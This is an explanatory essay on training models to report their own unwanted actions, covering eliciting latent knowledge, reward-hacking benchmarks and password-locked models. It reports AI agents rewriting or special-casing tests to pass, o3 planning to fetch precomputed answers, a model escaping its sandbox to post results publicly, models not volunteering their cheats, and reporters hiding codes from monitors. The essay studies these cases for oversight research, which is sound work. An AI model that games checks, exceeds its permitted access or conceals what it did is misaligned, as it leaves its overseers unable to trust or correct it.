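# Telling elicited from newly taught knowledge when a model is fine-tuned to report unwanted actions

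## Training a model to report its own unwanted actions

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage. An agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or send messages without a person approving each step. Agents sometimes do things that the people they work for would object to, and one proposed safeguard is to train a model to flag those actions. Much of the appeal is that the flagging model can start as a copy of the agent. If the agent's internal workings already contain the information that an action breaks something, the copy's do too, and a little training might be enough to make the copy report it.

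Training a model to flag its own unwanted actions may elicit knowledge, meaning that the model reports something it already knew, or it may teach the model to predict what a human reviewer would say. A model "knows" something here only in the sense that the information is in it in a form that can shape its output. Both kinds of model give the same answers on actions that the reviewers judged correctly, so a correct flag does not prove that the training elicited existing knowledge.

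An unwanted action is one that people would disapprove of if they knew the relevant facts and had reflected on them. An action can therefore be unwanted even if nobody has objected to it, for example because a reviewer approved a change after only a glance, or never learned that the agent copied a customer database. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case in which a model in internal use was instructed to post its results only to the messaging service Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results to a public code repository.

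### The procedure

Developers log what a model does across many tasks. People called labellers read a sample of the log and mark each action as acceptable or unwanted. These verdicts are the training labels, the answers that training pushes the model to reproduce. The developers then fine-tune a copy of the model on the labelled actions, which means they continue its training on this small, specialised set, slightly adjusting the numbers inside it. The fine-tuned copy, called the reporter, gives verdicts on actions that no labeller has seen. In a held-out test, the developers count how often the reporter agrees with the labels on actions they kept out of its training.

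Labellers read only a sample because reading takes a lot of time. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could eventually understand any action if they spent long enough on it, but that agents take too many actions for this, so developers have to settle on an amount of human time per action. The discussion below the essay gives the example of a coding agent that writes a change, runs some tests and submits the change for review. The reviewer has to understand parts of the existing code, the tests the agent added and the purpose of the change, then judge how good the work is and whether it does harm, for instance by opening a security hole. A reviewer will miss things in ten minutes that they would find in a day.

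Developers can put another model in the labeller's place, which is cheaper, though the labels may then be worse.

### An agent that edits the tests

A coding agent might be asked to fix a bug that makes one of a program's unit tests fail. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs the program on a known input and checks the output. The agent can make the tests pass by repairing the program, or by editing the test file so that the expected output matches whatever the broken program returns.

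Programmers have encountered this in practice, and *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes one whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file". To measure how often models do such things, Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written specification. For example, one task asks for a function that counts certain integers in a range, and the altered test requires an answer of 3 for an input where the correct count is 2. A correct program cannot pass, so a model that passes must have cheated. GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks built from real multi-file software, in which pairs of tests contradict each other. On these tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by modifying the tests (more than 79% of their cheats), despite explicit instructions not to.

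Zhong and colleagues knew which runs were cheats, so they could also use the transcripts to test models as stand-in labellers. Model-based monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on short, single-function problems but only 42–65% on multi-file problems.

Those models were from 2025. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran newer Claude models on the short problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180, and a model acting as judge caught every cheat in the study. The agents cheated by writing a special case, typically a branch in the program that checks for the input in the altered test and returns the value needed to pass. None of the cheats left an edited test behind. The edited test is still the easier example to think about, and a special case has much the same effect, since in both cases the check passes although the program is wrong.

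### Fact, standard and habit

To correctly flag the agent's edit to the test file other than by luck, a reporter needs knowledge of what the edit does, knowledge of the standard by which people would disapprove of it, and a habit of reporting such actions.

To report that it has edited a test to hide a bug, a model has to recognize that the old test was right, that the program is still broken, and that the edit conceals this. Noticing that a test file changed isn't enough, because tests have to change when programs do. The benchmark in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) consists of cases where a change to the program makes an old test fail, or leaves it passing but no longer checking anything useful, and the right response is to rewrite the test. In the repositories examined for *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 23% of commits (saved changes) made by coding agents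 added or modified test files, against 13% of other commits. A model that reported every test edit would raise many false alarms.

Someone can know what a model did and still be unsure whether it counts as cheating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes such a case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Agents working on a set of programming-contest problems wrongly assumed that the machine held the answers, and wrote code to read them. METR's reviewers knew this but found it unclear whether trying to read answers that did not exist was cheating. They decided to count it as cheating.

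Models can also have a standard that they do not act on. In one METR test, OpenAI's o3 planned to fetch the answer that the scoring system had already calculated and return it as its own. METR then asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hacks were in line with what the user wanted. This suggests that o3 doesn't simply say "no" to any question that sounds like an accusation. It seems to have been applying some standard, though not always METR's. On the one task where METR tried telling o3 not to cheat, the instruction made almost no difference to how often it planned to cheat.

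*Tmax* (2026) describes a similar run, in which the model was not asked about its behavior. The agent, TMAX-9B, was supposed to break a cipher but imported the cipher's internal key instead. In its written reasoning, the model called this cheating and said it needed to be fixed. It then noted that the task did not prohibit access to the key, and submitted the solution. This is only one anecdote, but it is recent and involves a much smaller model than o3.

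The habit is the easiest of the three to isolate. After each cheat, Ghosh asked the same model, with the whole conversation still in view, for a final report telling the user what it had changed, why, and anything else the user should know. All 55 reports on cheats named the special case, so the models could state it when asked. In one, the model wrote that the program passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". Before the request, in the text a user would have seen during the session, Sonnet 5.5 had mentioned the special case in none of 47 cheats, Opus 5.5 in none of 5, and Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, in 2 of 3. Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text while working, so it is more accurate to say they didn't volunteer the special case than that they concealed it.

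Fine-tuning can teach a model the habit of honest reporting while teaching it little else. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues in which the assistant answers a school-level question, rightly or wrongly, and then says truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave the model a secret objective in its instructions, told it to keep the objective confidential, and questioned it after the task. When asked directly, the original model never admitted to the objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always did, and it almost never confessed to an objective it did not have. The training dialogues contained no secret objectives, so the model could only have got its objective from its instructions. Asking whether its behaviour was harmful worked less well, partly because some objectives, such as booking only one expensive airline, were undesirable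 but not obviously harmful. To answer those questions, the model arguably needed a standard for judging harm that the training did not provide.

Whether fine-tuning elicited knowledge or taught it is therefore a separate question for each of the three components. In the case of the edited test, fine-tuning may have taught the reporter to recognise edits that hide a bug, which an untrained copy would have overlooked. Or the untrained copy may already have recognised such edits, and the reporter learned from the labels only that people mind them. Or the copy may already have known both things, and the reporter learned only to answer with a flag. All three reporters may do equally well in a held-out test. Evidence about one component is weak evidence about the others, so the result of Li and colleagues, for instance, does not show that a fine-tuned model will report consequences of its actions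 that it was never told about.

Measuring how much information the model has to learn from its labels might help distinguish elicited knowledge from newly taught knowledge. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that eliciting a capability the model already has takes few bits of information from the training data, while teaching one it lacks takes many.

### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding an ability

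An evaluator who claims that fine-tuning elicited an ability has to say what it means for the model to have had that ability before. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give informal definitions in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* and remark that they know of no rigorous ones. The definitions were for experiments in which they hid a model's abilities behind a password and then tried to recover them.

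In their terms, a model *exhibits* an ability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task, which often depends on the wording and format of the prompt. A model *possesses* an ability if some reasonable prompt leads the model to exhibit it. A prompt that effectively provides the ability itself does not count as reasonable. The ability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor if some prompt brings it out but that person does not know which one.

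In their example, the task is to translate single words from French to English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is fair, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is unreasonable. A perfect score would then show that the model can look words up, but not whether it knew any French.

Ghosh's request for a final report easily passes this test, because Ghosh asked what changed and why without hinting that there was a special case to find. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 therefore could already report their cheats but did not do so until somebody asked. The ability was hardly hidden, since any user might type the prompt that elicits it.

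When a model is trained to report unwanted actions, whether a prompt supplies the answer depends on which component is being tested. Suppose the prompt contains the team's written policy on editing tests. A correct verdict is then no evidence that the model already knew the standard. But the policy doesn't reveal whether this particular edit hides a bug, so the prompt can still test whether the model knows that. If the prompt instead includes the statement "the old test was correct", it gives away the fact but can still test whether the model knows the standard.

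Greenblatt and colleagues point out that the definitions leave out abilities which no prompt brings out but which fine-tuning could easily elicit. Such an ability would count as elicited in the sense used above, because the model had what it needed before the fine-tuning, but under these definitions the model did not "possess" it. It is also hard to show that a model lacks an ability, since a better prompt may exist that nobody has tried. If a copy of the agent without the fine-tuning fails to recognise a bad edit, the fine-tuning may have taught the agent to recognise it, or the evaluator may have used a poor prompt.

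### What depends on the answer

Suppose the agent weakens a test in a way that a labeller with ten minutes does not notice. A reporter that learned to imitate labellers will call the edit acceptable, as the labeller would, while one that draws on the model's own knowledge may flag it. A reporter could be most useful for bad edits that labellers would miss, and an imitator does not help with those. When labellers can catch a bad edit themselves, a reporter mainly saves them time.

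*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an extreme version. A model predicts what cameras will show, and some courses of action tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model "knows" about the tampering, but people watching the footage can't see it and would change their verdict if they learned of it. The companion text, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, uses "direct translation" for a mapping from the model's picture of the world to the human one, and "human simulator" for a mapping that fills in what a person would infer from the same observations.

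A model can be wrong about what an edit does, and a reporter that faithfully passes on the model's view will then be wrong too. Newly taught knowledge is also a bigger problem for some parts of reporting than for others. Fine-tuning can teach the habit of reporting without harm, as long as the habit carries over to new cases. Teaching the standard for what counts as unwanted may even be desirable, since people set that standard and a model has no special claim to know it better. But labels made in a hurry may teach the model what annoys a busy reviewer instead of what people would disapprove of on reflection. Teaching is most harmful for facts about what an action did, because labels can convey only the facts the labeller noticed.

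More careful labelling would help with that last problem, but it would not show which kind of reporter the training produced. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The agent may instead generalise to giving answers that people would judge to be true. The theorem rules out only certainty, so evidence could still make one kind of reporter more likely than the other.

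## Why the same labels fit an honest reporter and an imitator of the labeller

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set its 2021 problem in a building it called the SmartVault. The vault holds a diamond and is full of machinery for stopping thieves. An AI system operates the machinery because no person could do it well. People can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot follow the system's more complicated plans. They want to know whether the diamond is really in the room when the picture looks fine.

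### The vault and its two reporters

The main part of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the video that will follow. A search procedure tries many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest. A plan that ends with the diamond gone and a picture of it in front of the camera gets the same rating as a plan that stops the thief. But to predict the misleading video correctly, the predictor must have accounted for the picture, so that information is somewhere in its internal calculations.

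Developers then add a reporter, which draws on those internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They don't know the right answers for the complicated plans, so they train it on cases where a weaker AI runs the vault and people can tell from the video and the list of actions what happened, including any tampering. They hope a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will also do so for plans nobody understands. In the coding agent example, the code changes and test results that a reviewer reads correspond to the video, and an edited test that hides a bug corresponds to the picture in front of the camera.

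This training could produce either of two reporters. To define them precisely, ARC supposes that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables that specifies how the probability of each depends on the others. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human network might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". A direct translator uses the predictor's variables to locate the diamond and reports the matching value of the human variable. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and reports what a person would conclude from them. When a picture covers the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

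The two reporters agree on the training cases. Let $w$ be what the model has worked out about an action and $e$ be the evidence that the labeller sees. The direct translator's answer $T(w)$ depends on $w$, and the human simulator's answer $S(e)$ depends only on $e$. Whenever the labeller can tell from $e$ what happened, $T(w)$ and $S(e)$ both equal the label. The loss, the penalty that training reduces, is calculated from the answers and the labels, so it is the same for both reporters. In Bayesian terms, the labels are equally probable whether the model is a direct translator or a human simulator, so they don't change the odds between the two hypotheses. Any number of additional correct labels would leave those odds unchanged, as would a held-out test with correct labels.

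Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives the same argument in everyday language. If the answers in the training set contain no mistakes, training rewards a model equally for telling the truth and for telling the questioner what the questioner believes. Correct labels can still rule out other reporters, such as one that approves everything.

Friedl and colleagues describe a similar case in which an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers have no measurements of sunshine, so the training score cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone. Asked about sunshine, an honest system would give its best guess. Another system could do as well in training and then give whatever answer the evaluators would judge to be true. The impossibility theorem covers any training strategy that is indifferent between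 agents that score as well as possible under every change of conditions. It does not cover strategies that favour one way of arriving at an answer over another, and most of the proposed remedies try to add such a preference.

### Errors in the labels

Labellers make mistakes, and when those mistakes follow a pattern, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does. Suppose the reviewers of the coding agent's work tend to approve a weakened test when the agent's note describes the old test as outdated, and this makes 20 of 1,000 labels wrong. For each label, the direct translator puts 99% probability on the correct answer, while the human simulator puts 99% on the reviewer's answer.

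A standard loss charges a reporter $-\log_2 p$ bits for each label, where $p$ is the probability that the reporter gave to that label. (The same unit can measure how much a model learned from its training data.) A label that a reporter expected with 99% probability costs 0.0145 bits. A label that it gave only 1% costs 6.64 bits. The totals are:

- Direct translator: 980 × 0.0145 + 20 × 6.64 ≈ 147 bits
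- Human simulator: 1,000 × 0.0145 ≈ 14.5 bits

The difference of about 133 bits comes entirely from the 20 errors. It makes the labels about $10^{40}$ times more probable under the human simulator than under the direct translator. The human simulator is the right account of how the labels arose, since a human produced them. Lowering the direct translator's confidence helps little. Even at 98%, the best setting for this many errors, the labels take 141 bits to encode.

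This happens only if the errors are systematic. If the reviewers had made 20 random slips, a simulator couldn't have predicted them either, and both reporters would have needed 147 bits.

Collecting more labels with the same error rate widens the gap, to about 1,330 bits with 10,000 labels. A training procedure may have a built-in preference for the direct translator, for example because it is simpler, and that preference can outweigh a few errors. ARC calls this a margin of error. In the calculation above, each systematic error uses 6.6 bits of this margin. Real training does not weigh hypotheses this exactly, so the figures only roughly indicate how many errors a given preference could outweigh.

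A third possible reporter also fits all 1,000 labels. It reports what the model knows about the edit, except that it approves whenever the agent's note calls the old test outdated. This reporter would have the same loss as the human simulator and would still catch many edits that a reviewer would miss. So the errors are evidence against a pure direct translator, but they do not show that the reporter training selects imitates people on every question.

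ARC suggests several ways to keep errors out of the labels. One is to penalise an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong, which leaves out borderline verdicts. Another AI can also point out how the person might be mistaken, so that they withhold a judgement they would have got wrong. Developers can also find the few labels that push the reporter hardest towards imitation and check them again. ARC thinks an error rate of one in a billion might be achievable with enough care, though ten-minute reviews of an agent's code are nowhere near that. But ARC treats errors as the lesser problem, because the honest reporter and the imitator fit the labels equally well even when every label is right.

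### Attempts to break the tie

ARC looked for remedies by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a plausible situation where the method would produce a bad reporter. The situation doesn't have to be likely, so a counterexample shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, but doesn't show how often it would fail in practice.

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center opened the game to outsiders. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Each prize-winning proposal had survived the counterexamples published up to then, but the center still found a counterexample to each main family of proposals.

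Labels are better when an operator tampers with the vault on purpose, because the operator knows what they did and can correctly label cases that would fool an observer. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong, and the direct translator gets it right. However, a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all hundred. That reporter would match every label but fail on an attack that relies on physics no person knows.

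A penalty on complexity would favour a direct translator over a human simulator only if the translator is simpler, and for a large enough predictor it may not be, even if it has to answer only one kind of question. The translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human ones, whereas the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But that model has a fixed size, and the dictionary may grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the definition of "a person in the room" could be very long.

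**Penalising computation** might favour a direct translator over a human simulator. To answer a single question, the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning about the whole video, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. ARC found this idea more promising, and left open whether a well-chosen training set could make it work. However, the person's reasoning may not be very hard to simulate in the training cases. No simulator could answer some questions, such as what an encrypted message says, but the predictor probably couldn't either, so these questions give the translator no advantage.

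A related proposal penalises a reporter for relying on results that the predictor reaches late in its calculation. This should count against the human simulator, which needs the predicted video, because the predictor produces the video last. But if a thief rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and only then decides whether to steal it, the predictor can work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can work out whether they are right. A reporter that answers as soon as either question is settled would then get a smaller penalty than an honest one, even though it would say the diamond is safe when the thief goes on to steal it.

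Two situations can produce identical videos even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has taken it in the other. A human simulator gives the same answer in both because it uses only the video, while a direct translator gives different answers because the predictor's internal state differs. Several entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with that state.

The Alignment Research Center answered with a reporter that uses the predictor's state, its internal numbers, as a random seed, the starting number from which a program generates random-looking choices. Suppose a person who saw the video would be 90% sure that the diamond was safe. The reporter works out that probability as a human simulator would, then uses the seed to pick an answer at random, so that it answers "gone" 10% of the time. Its answers depend on the predictor's state and earn the reward, but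 they have nothing to do with the theft. This reporter is hardly more complicated than the original simulator. The best proposals of this type received only an honourable mention because the center had already published this kind of counterexample.

A reporter on the coding agent could use the same trick. It could flag a few of the unclear edits more or less at random, and this would satisfy an evaluator who checked only whether its verdicts changed with the model's internal state.

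Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when a second AI can use its answers, for example to guess the predictor's internal state, because random answers would be little help. A reporter could earn this reward by hiding a code in its choice of words. If developers strip out the wording, it can hide the code in its answers to questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. That is harder, and the Alignment Research Center had to make an extra pessimistic assumption to rule the proposal out, so it awarded prizes for the versions that required this assumption.

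One prize-winning proposal would penalize a reporter whose answer flips suddenly between similar events. Suppose thieves raise a screen in front of the camera, faster in each example. At some speed, the screen goes up between two frames and a viewer sees nothing happen. The human simulator's answer then flips from "gone" to "safe", although the event has barely changed. The penalty would catch this if similar events always had similar internal states, but they may not. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes the world it describes.

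### Four possible outcomes

A reporter may be a direct translator or a human simulator, and whichever it is, the ability it relies on may have been in the model before fine-tuning or may have come from the labels. For an edited test that hides a bug, the four combinations are:

| | Elicited | Taught |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct translator** | The model could already recognise that the edit hides a bug, and now reports it. | The model learned from the labelled examples to recognise such edits, and reports what it now recognises. |
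| **Human simulator** | The model could already predict how a reviewer would react, and now outputs that prediction. | The model learned these reviewers' habits from the labels, and outputs a prediction based on them. |

A human simulator can also be elicited rather than newly taught, though this possibility is easy to overlook. Language models learn from text in which many people approve, object and complain, and a model that predicts this text well must also predict human judgement well. Fine-tuning on reviewers' verdicts may do little more than direct this existing ability at the agent's actions.

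In an appendix, ARC discusses how a reporter could reuse the predictor's model of human behaviour, which the predictor already needs if it models a world with people in it. ARC considers such reuse almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and reporter together. The main text sets reuse aside because preventing it would not stop a reporter from building a model of people from scratch. For a fine-tuned copy of a language model, reuse seems the more pressing worry. A simulator of people might be too complex to learn from scratch with a few hundred labels, but those labels are enough for the copy to learn to use one it already has.

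Showing that fine-tuning elicited existing knowledge therefore does not show that the reporter is honest. If the reporter learned its task from very few labels, they probably taught it little, but it could have needed so few because it already knew how reviewers react. ARC similarly points out that some methods that let a reporter learn from less data might favour the human simulator.

A taught direct translator may also be more useful than an elicited simulator. A model that has learned to compare a test with the program's specification might find mismatches that no labeller noticed.

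### Disapproval on reflection

To say whether an action is unwanted, a reporter has to predict what informed people would think of it on reflection, so even an honest reporter has to model people. It differs from a human simulator in whom it models and what it assumes they know.

Let $J_L(x)$ be the verdict the actual labeller would give on information $x$, and $J_R(x)$ the verdict people would reach after reflecting on the same information. As before, $e$ is the evidence the labeller sees and $w$ is what the model has worked out. A human simulator outputs $J_L(e)$, while a reporter that answers the intended question outputs $J_R(w)$.

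The honest reporter and the imitator can give different answers because the labeller is missing facts. If a reviewer never opens the test file, the edit is in $w$ but missing from $e$. They can also differ because the labeller applies a different standard. A reviewer may know that the agent copied a customer database to make debugging easier and approve it at the end of a long day, although the same reviewer would object after thinking about it. A reporter can also be a mix of the two. One that outputs $J_L(w)$ predicts what this labeller would say if told everything the model knows, so it would report the hidden edit but not the copied database.

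ARC mostly avoids the question of standards. It wants the reporter to answer only concrete questions whose answer would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened, such as whether the diamond is in the room. It suggests leaving harder questions of value to later, better-informed versions of ourselves. With the reporter's help, a person compares the situations they might be in a day from now and picks the version of themselves they would most trust to decide. That version picks another, and so on. ARC admits that small errors could add up, but points out that people already run much the same risk when they make choices about their own lives. For the coding agent, this approach would mean asking whether the old test was right and whether the program is still broken, and letting people decide whether they mind.

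Another option is to train the reporter on judgements of increasing quality and hope that it extends the pattern. Some contest entrants proposed collecting verdicts from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, $H(1)$, $H(2)$, ..., $H(N)$. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter might learn to imitate an evaluator only slightly better than $H(N)$, who could still miss some kinds of tampering. If each verdict is labelled with its evaluator's number, the reporter has to reproduce each evaluator's mistakes, and it may have no sensible answer when asked for the verdict of an evaluator far more careful than any in its training.

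Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried something like this on small models. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and the reward partly depended on how easily an imaginary grader could be swayed. When the user's answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and $s$ points for approving it, with $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5 in training. The prompt stated how suggestible the grader was. After training, the researchers set the suggestibility in the prompt to zero, a value the model had not seen in training. The rate of wrong approvals averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained with the same rewards but without the description.

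That is a large improvement, but a modest test of extrapolation. For values of $s$ below 1, honest answers already earned more reward in training, so the model only had to continue that pattern. It worked in six of nine training runs. In the other three, the model never lost its original habit of agreeing with the user.

A second experiment trained a model on slanted political articles, each marked with its slant, and then asked for an unbiased one. An automated grader rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, against 49.8% when the training articles were unmarked. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the markings undid part of the damage and brought out nothing new. Neither experiment involved facts the grader could not have checked.

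### Whether honest answering is easier to learn

ARC found it plausible at first sight that ordinary training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor has to understand the situation anyway and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer. Machine-learning researchers often add that a model that learns honesty early in training will stay honest, because that requires only small updates, while switching would require a larger one.

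Harris and colleagues give a related argument, based on the tendency of neural networks to fit simple rules before complicated ones. If a pretrained model already has a clear concept of, say, a broken program, then "flag edits that hide a broken program" is a simple rule for it, and it may treat the labellers' occasional errors as noise. They cite a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues, in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of its mistakes. Further training that made the relevant concept more prominent in the strong model helped it correct more. The strong models still copied many of the errors, which Harris and colleagues attribute to errors that are themselves simple. For example, "agree with the user" is a short rule, and following it reduces the loss a lot when labellers like agreement.

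Others expect training to produce imitators as models improve. ARC cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that the best possible predictor of which button a person presses will always take that person into account. A weak model may fail to detect the pattern in its labeller's errors and use the truth to approximate the labels, but a stronger model is better at detecting that pattern. The counterexample about complexity also supports this view, since a larger model may be harder to translate while people remain just as complicated.

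The Alignment Research Center also questioned whether early honesty lasts. A model may develop a new way of representing the world alongside the old one, and the reporter then needs a second dictionary to translate it. Learning to simulate people for the new part may be easier than learning that dictionary. The reporter would then translate some of what the model knows and imitate people about the rest.

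Much of this disagreement is about what a pretrained model already contains. If it clearly represents "this program is still broken" but only vaguely represents what this particular reviewer would notice, simplicity favours the honest reporter. If it represents both clearly, simplicity doesn't settle much, and a few systematic errors in the labels could decide which reporter it learns. The answer probably varies between questions. A coding model represents well whether a program returns the wrong number, but it may represent the long-term effect of a change to a large system mainly through what people say about such changes. The same reporter could then be honest about the wrong number and imitate the labeller about the long-term effect, so a single verdict on it would be misleading.

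### Interpretations that make the labels true

Even a reporter that never simulates anyone may misread the model. A direct translator needs a dictionary that connects words such as "diamond" to features of the model's internal state. When a person translates between two languages, speakers of either can correct them. Here, corrections come only from the labeller, and nothing on the model's side can signal a misreading. Training can therefore select any dictionary that makes the labeller's answers true, and there may be many.

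Logic gives a reason to expect this. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. Logicians routinely build such interpretations out of numbers, whatever the sentences were originally about. A large network also contains plenty of material for building them. The word "diamond" could become connected to the feature for eggs if the two happened to match across the training cases.

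In the coding example, the reporter could learn to use the phrase "hides a bug" for an internal feature that detects an unexplained change to an expected value. It would be accurately describing a real feature, and it might agree with every verdict on the labelled edits, but it would miss any agent that hides a bug and writes a convincing explanation. If the labellers also make systematic errors, a dictionary that absorbs those errors fits the labels better than the correct one, and the reporter repeats the labellers' mistakes without containing any model of a labeller.

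More varied labels and a penalty on complicated dictionaries would remove many accidental matches, because few things coincide everywhere. They would help less with systematic errors, which more data reinforces. The objection is probably weaker for a language model than for the predictor in the vault, which may never have used a word. A language model has used "bug" in millions of contexts and writes programs that depend on what it means. A reporter that starts as a copy of such a model inherits that usage, although fine-tuning could shift it.

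Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem. *ELK Thought Dump* compares the reporter's task to that of the "radical interpreter", a hypothetical being who has all the information needed to work out what a language means but does not yet understand it. People want a reporter because they often can't consult the physical facts, as the radical interpreter could.

They can, however, look at what a feature does inside the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists informal signs that a model knows a fact. None is strictly necessary, but together they are strong evidence. One sign is a feature that reliably correlates with the fact and helps the model do its task because of that correlation. A feature for eggs would not help the predictor work out what the camera will show after a theft. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* takes up a related idea and looks for an explanation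 of a model's predictions in terms of the numbers inside the model and the inputs it receives. For the coding agent, the corresponding check is whether the agent used the feature that the reporter reads when it decided to change the test and leave the program alone.

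## Password-locked models: hiding an ability and recovering it by fine-tuning

To test whether a method brings out hidden knowledge, an evaluator needs a model that certainly has some. Natural examples are scarce because someone first has to show that a model has an ability it fails to display. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid abilities on purpose. Their password-locked models do a task well when the prompt contains a password and imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The researchers can use the password to check that the ability is there. Then, leaving the password out of the prompts, they fine-tune the model on some examples and measure how much of the ability comes back.

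Undoing a chatbot's safety training looks similar but is harder to interpret. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and a little more fine-tuning often makes it comply again. The refusals may have only hidden what the model could do, so that the extra training elicited it, or the safety training may have partly erased the ability, so that the new examples restored it. There is no password that would show whether the ability was still intact before the extra training. With a password-locked model, recovery counts as elicitation as long as the new examples could not have taught the ability by themselves.

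*Password-locked models* (Roger, 2023) introduced these models as a way to test evaluations of dangerous abilities. Roger also worried that fine-tuning may make a model look more capable than it was, because it can teach new skills. Training only a small part of the model might elicit an ability without teaching much, and Roger suggested using password-locked models to check that this restricted training is still strong enough to unlock a hidden ability.

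### Building the lock

The training set for a lock combines two kinds of example:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\; y_{\text{weak}})\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\; y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y_{\text{weak}}$ is a weak model's answer, $y_{\text{strong}}$ is a strong model's answer, and pwd is the password, which goes both before and after the problem. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", presumably to keep the model from treating any extra sentence as the password.

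The whole experiment has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a capable base model to do the task as well as possible. This strong model writes the good answers. (For multiple-choice questions, the researchers simply used the correct answers.)
2. Fine-tune a smaller model to imitate the good answers. It does this badly, and its attempts are the weak answers. Without this step, the small model often doesn't attempt the task at all.
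3. Train a fresh copy of the capable base model on the combined set. This is the locked model.
4. Fine-tune the locked model on new problems with good answers, called demonstrations, without ever using the password. Then test it on problems kept out of all the training.

The researchers did this for four tasks.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
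| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Code critiques | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's explanations |
| Multiple choice | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

The critique task is the closest in content to reporting an unwanted action. GPT-4 added a mistake to each working program and explained it. The locked model saw only the broken program and had to explain the mistake, much as a model reporting an unwanted action would have to explain why an edited test hides a bug.

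### How many demonstrations it takes

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. One solved problem cannot teach a model to program, so nearly all of the recovered ability must already have been in the model.

When the researchers used a single demonstration, they trained on it between 256 and 1,024 times and chose the number of repetitions that gave the best accuracy on the test problems. An evaluator with only one labelled example could not make that choice.

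Recovering the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a single letter gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. One of four equally likely letters conveys 2 bits, while a yes-or-no verdict on an agent's action conveys at most 1. If only 5% of the logged actions are unwanted, the average verdict conveys about 0.29 bits, because the model can usually guess that it will be "acceptable". By this rough measure, 300 multiple-choice answers carry as much information as about 2,100 verdicts. A model that needs a couple of thousand labels to report unwanted actions might therefore still be drawing on something it already knew.

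Developers could ask labellers to explain each verdict, which would probably reduce the number of labels needed. But an explanation contains more of what the labeller knows and thinks, so it could teach the reporter more.

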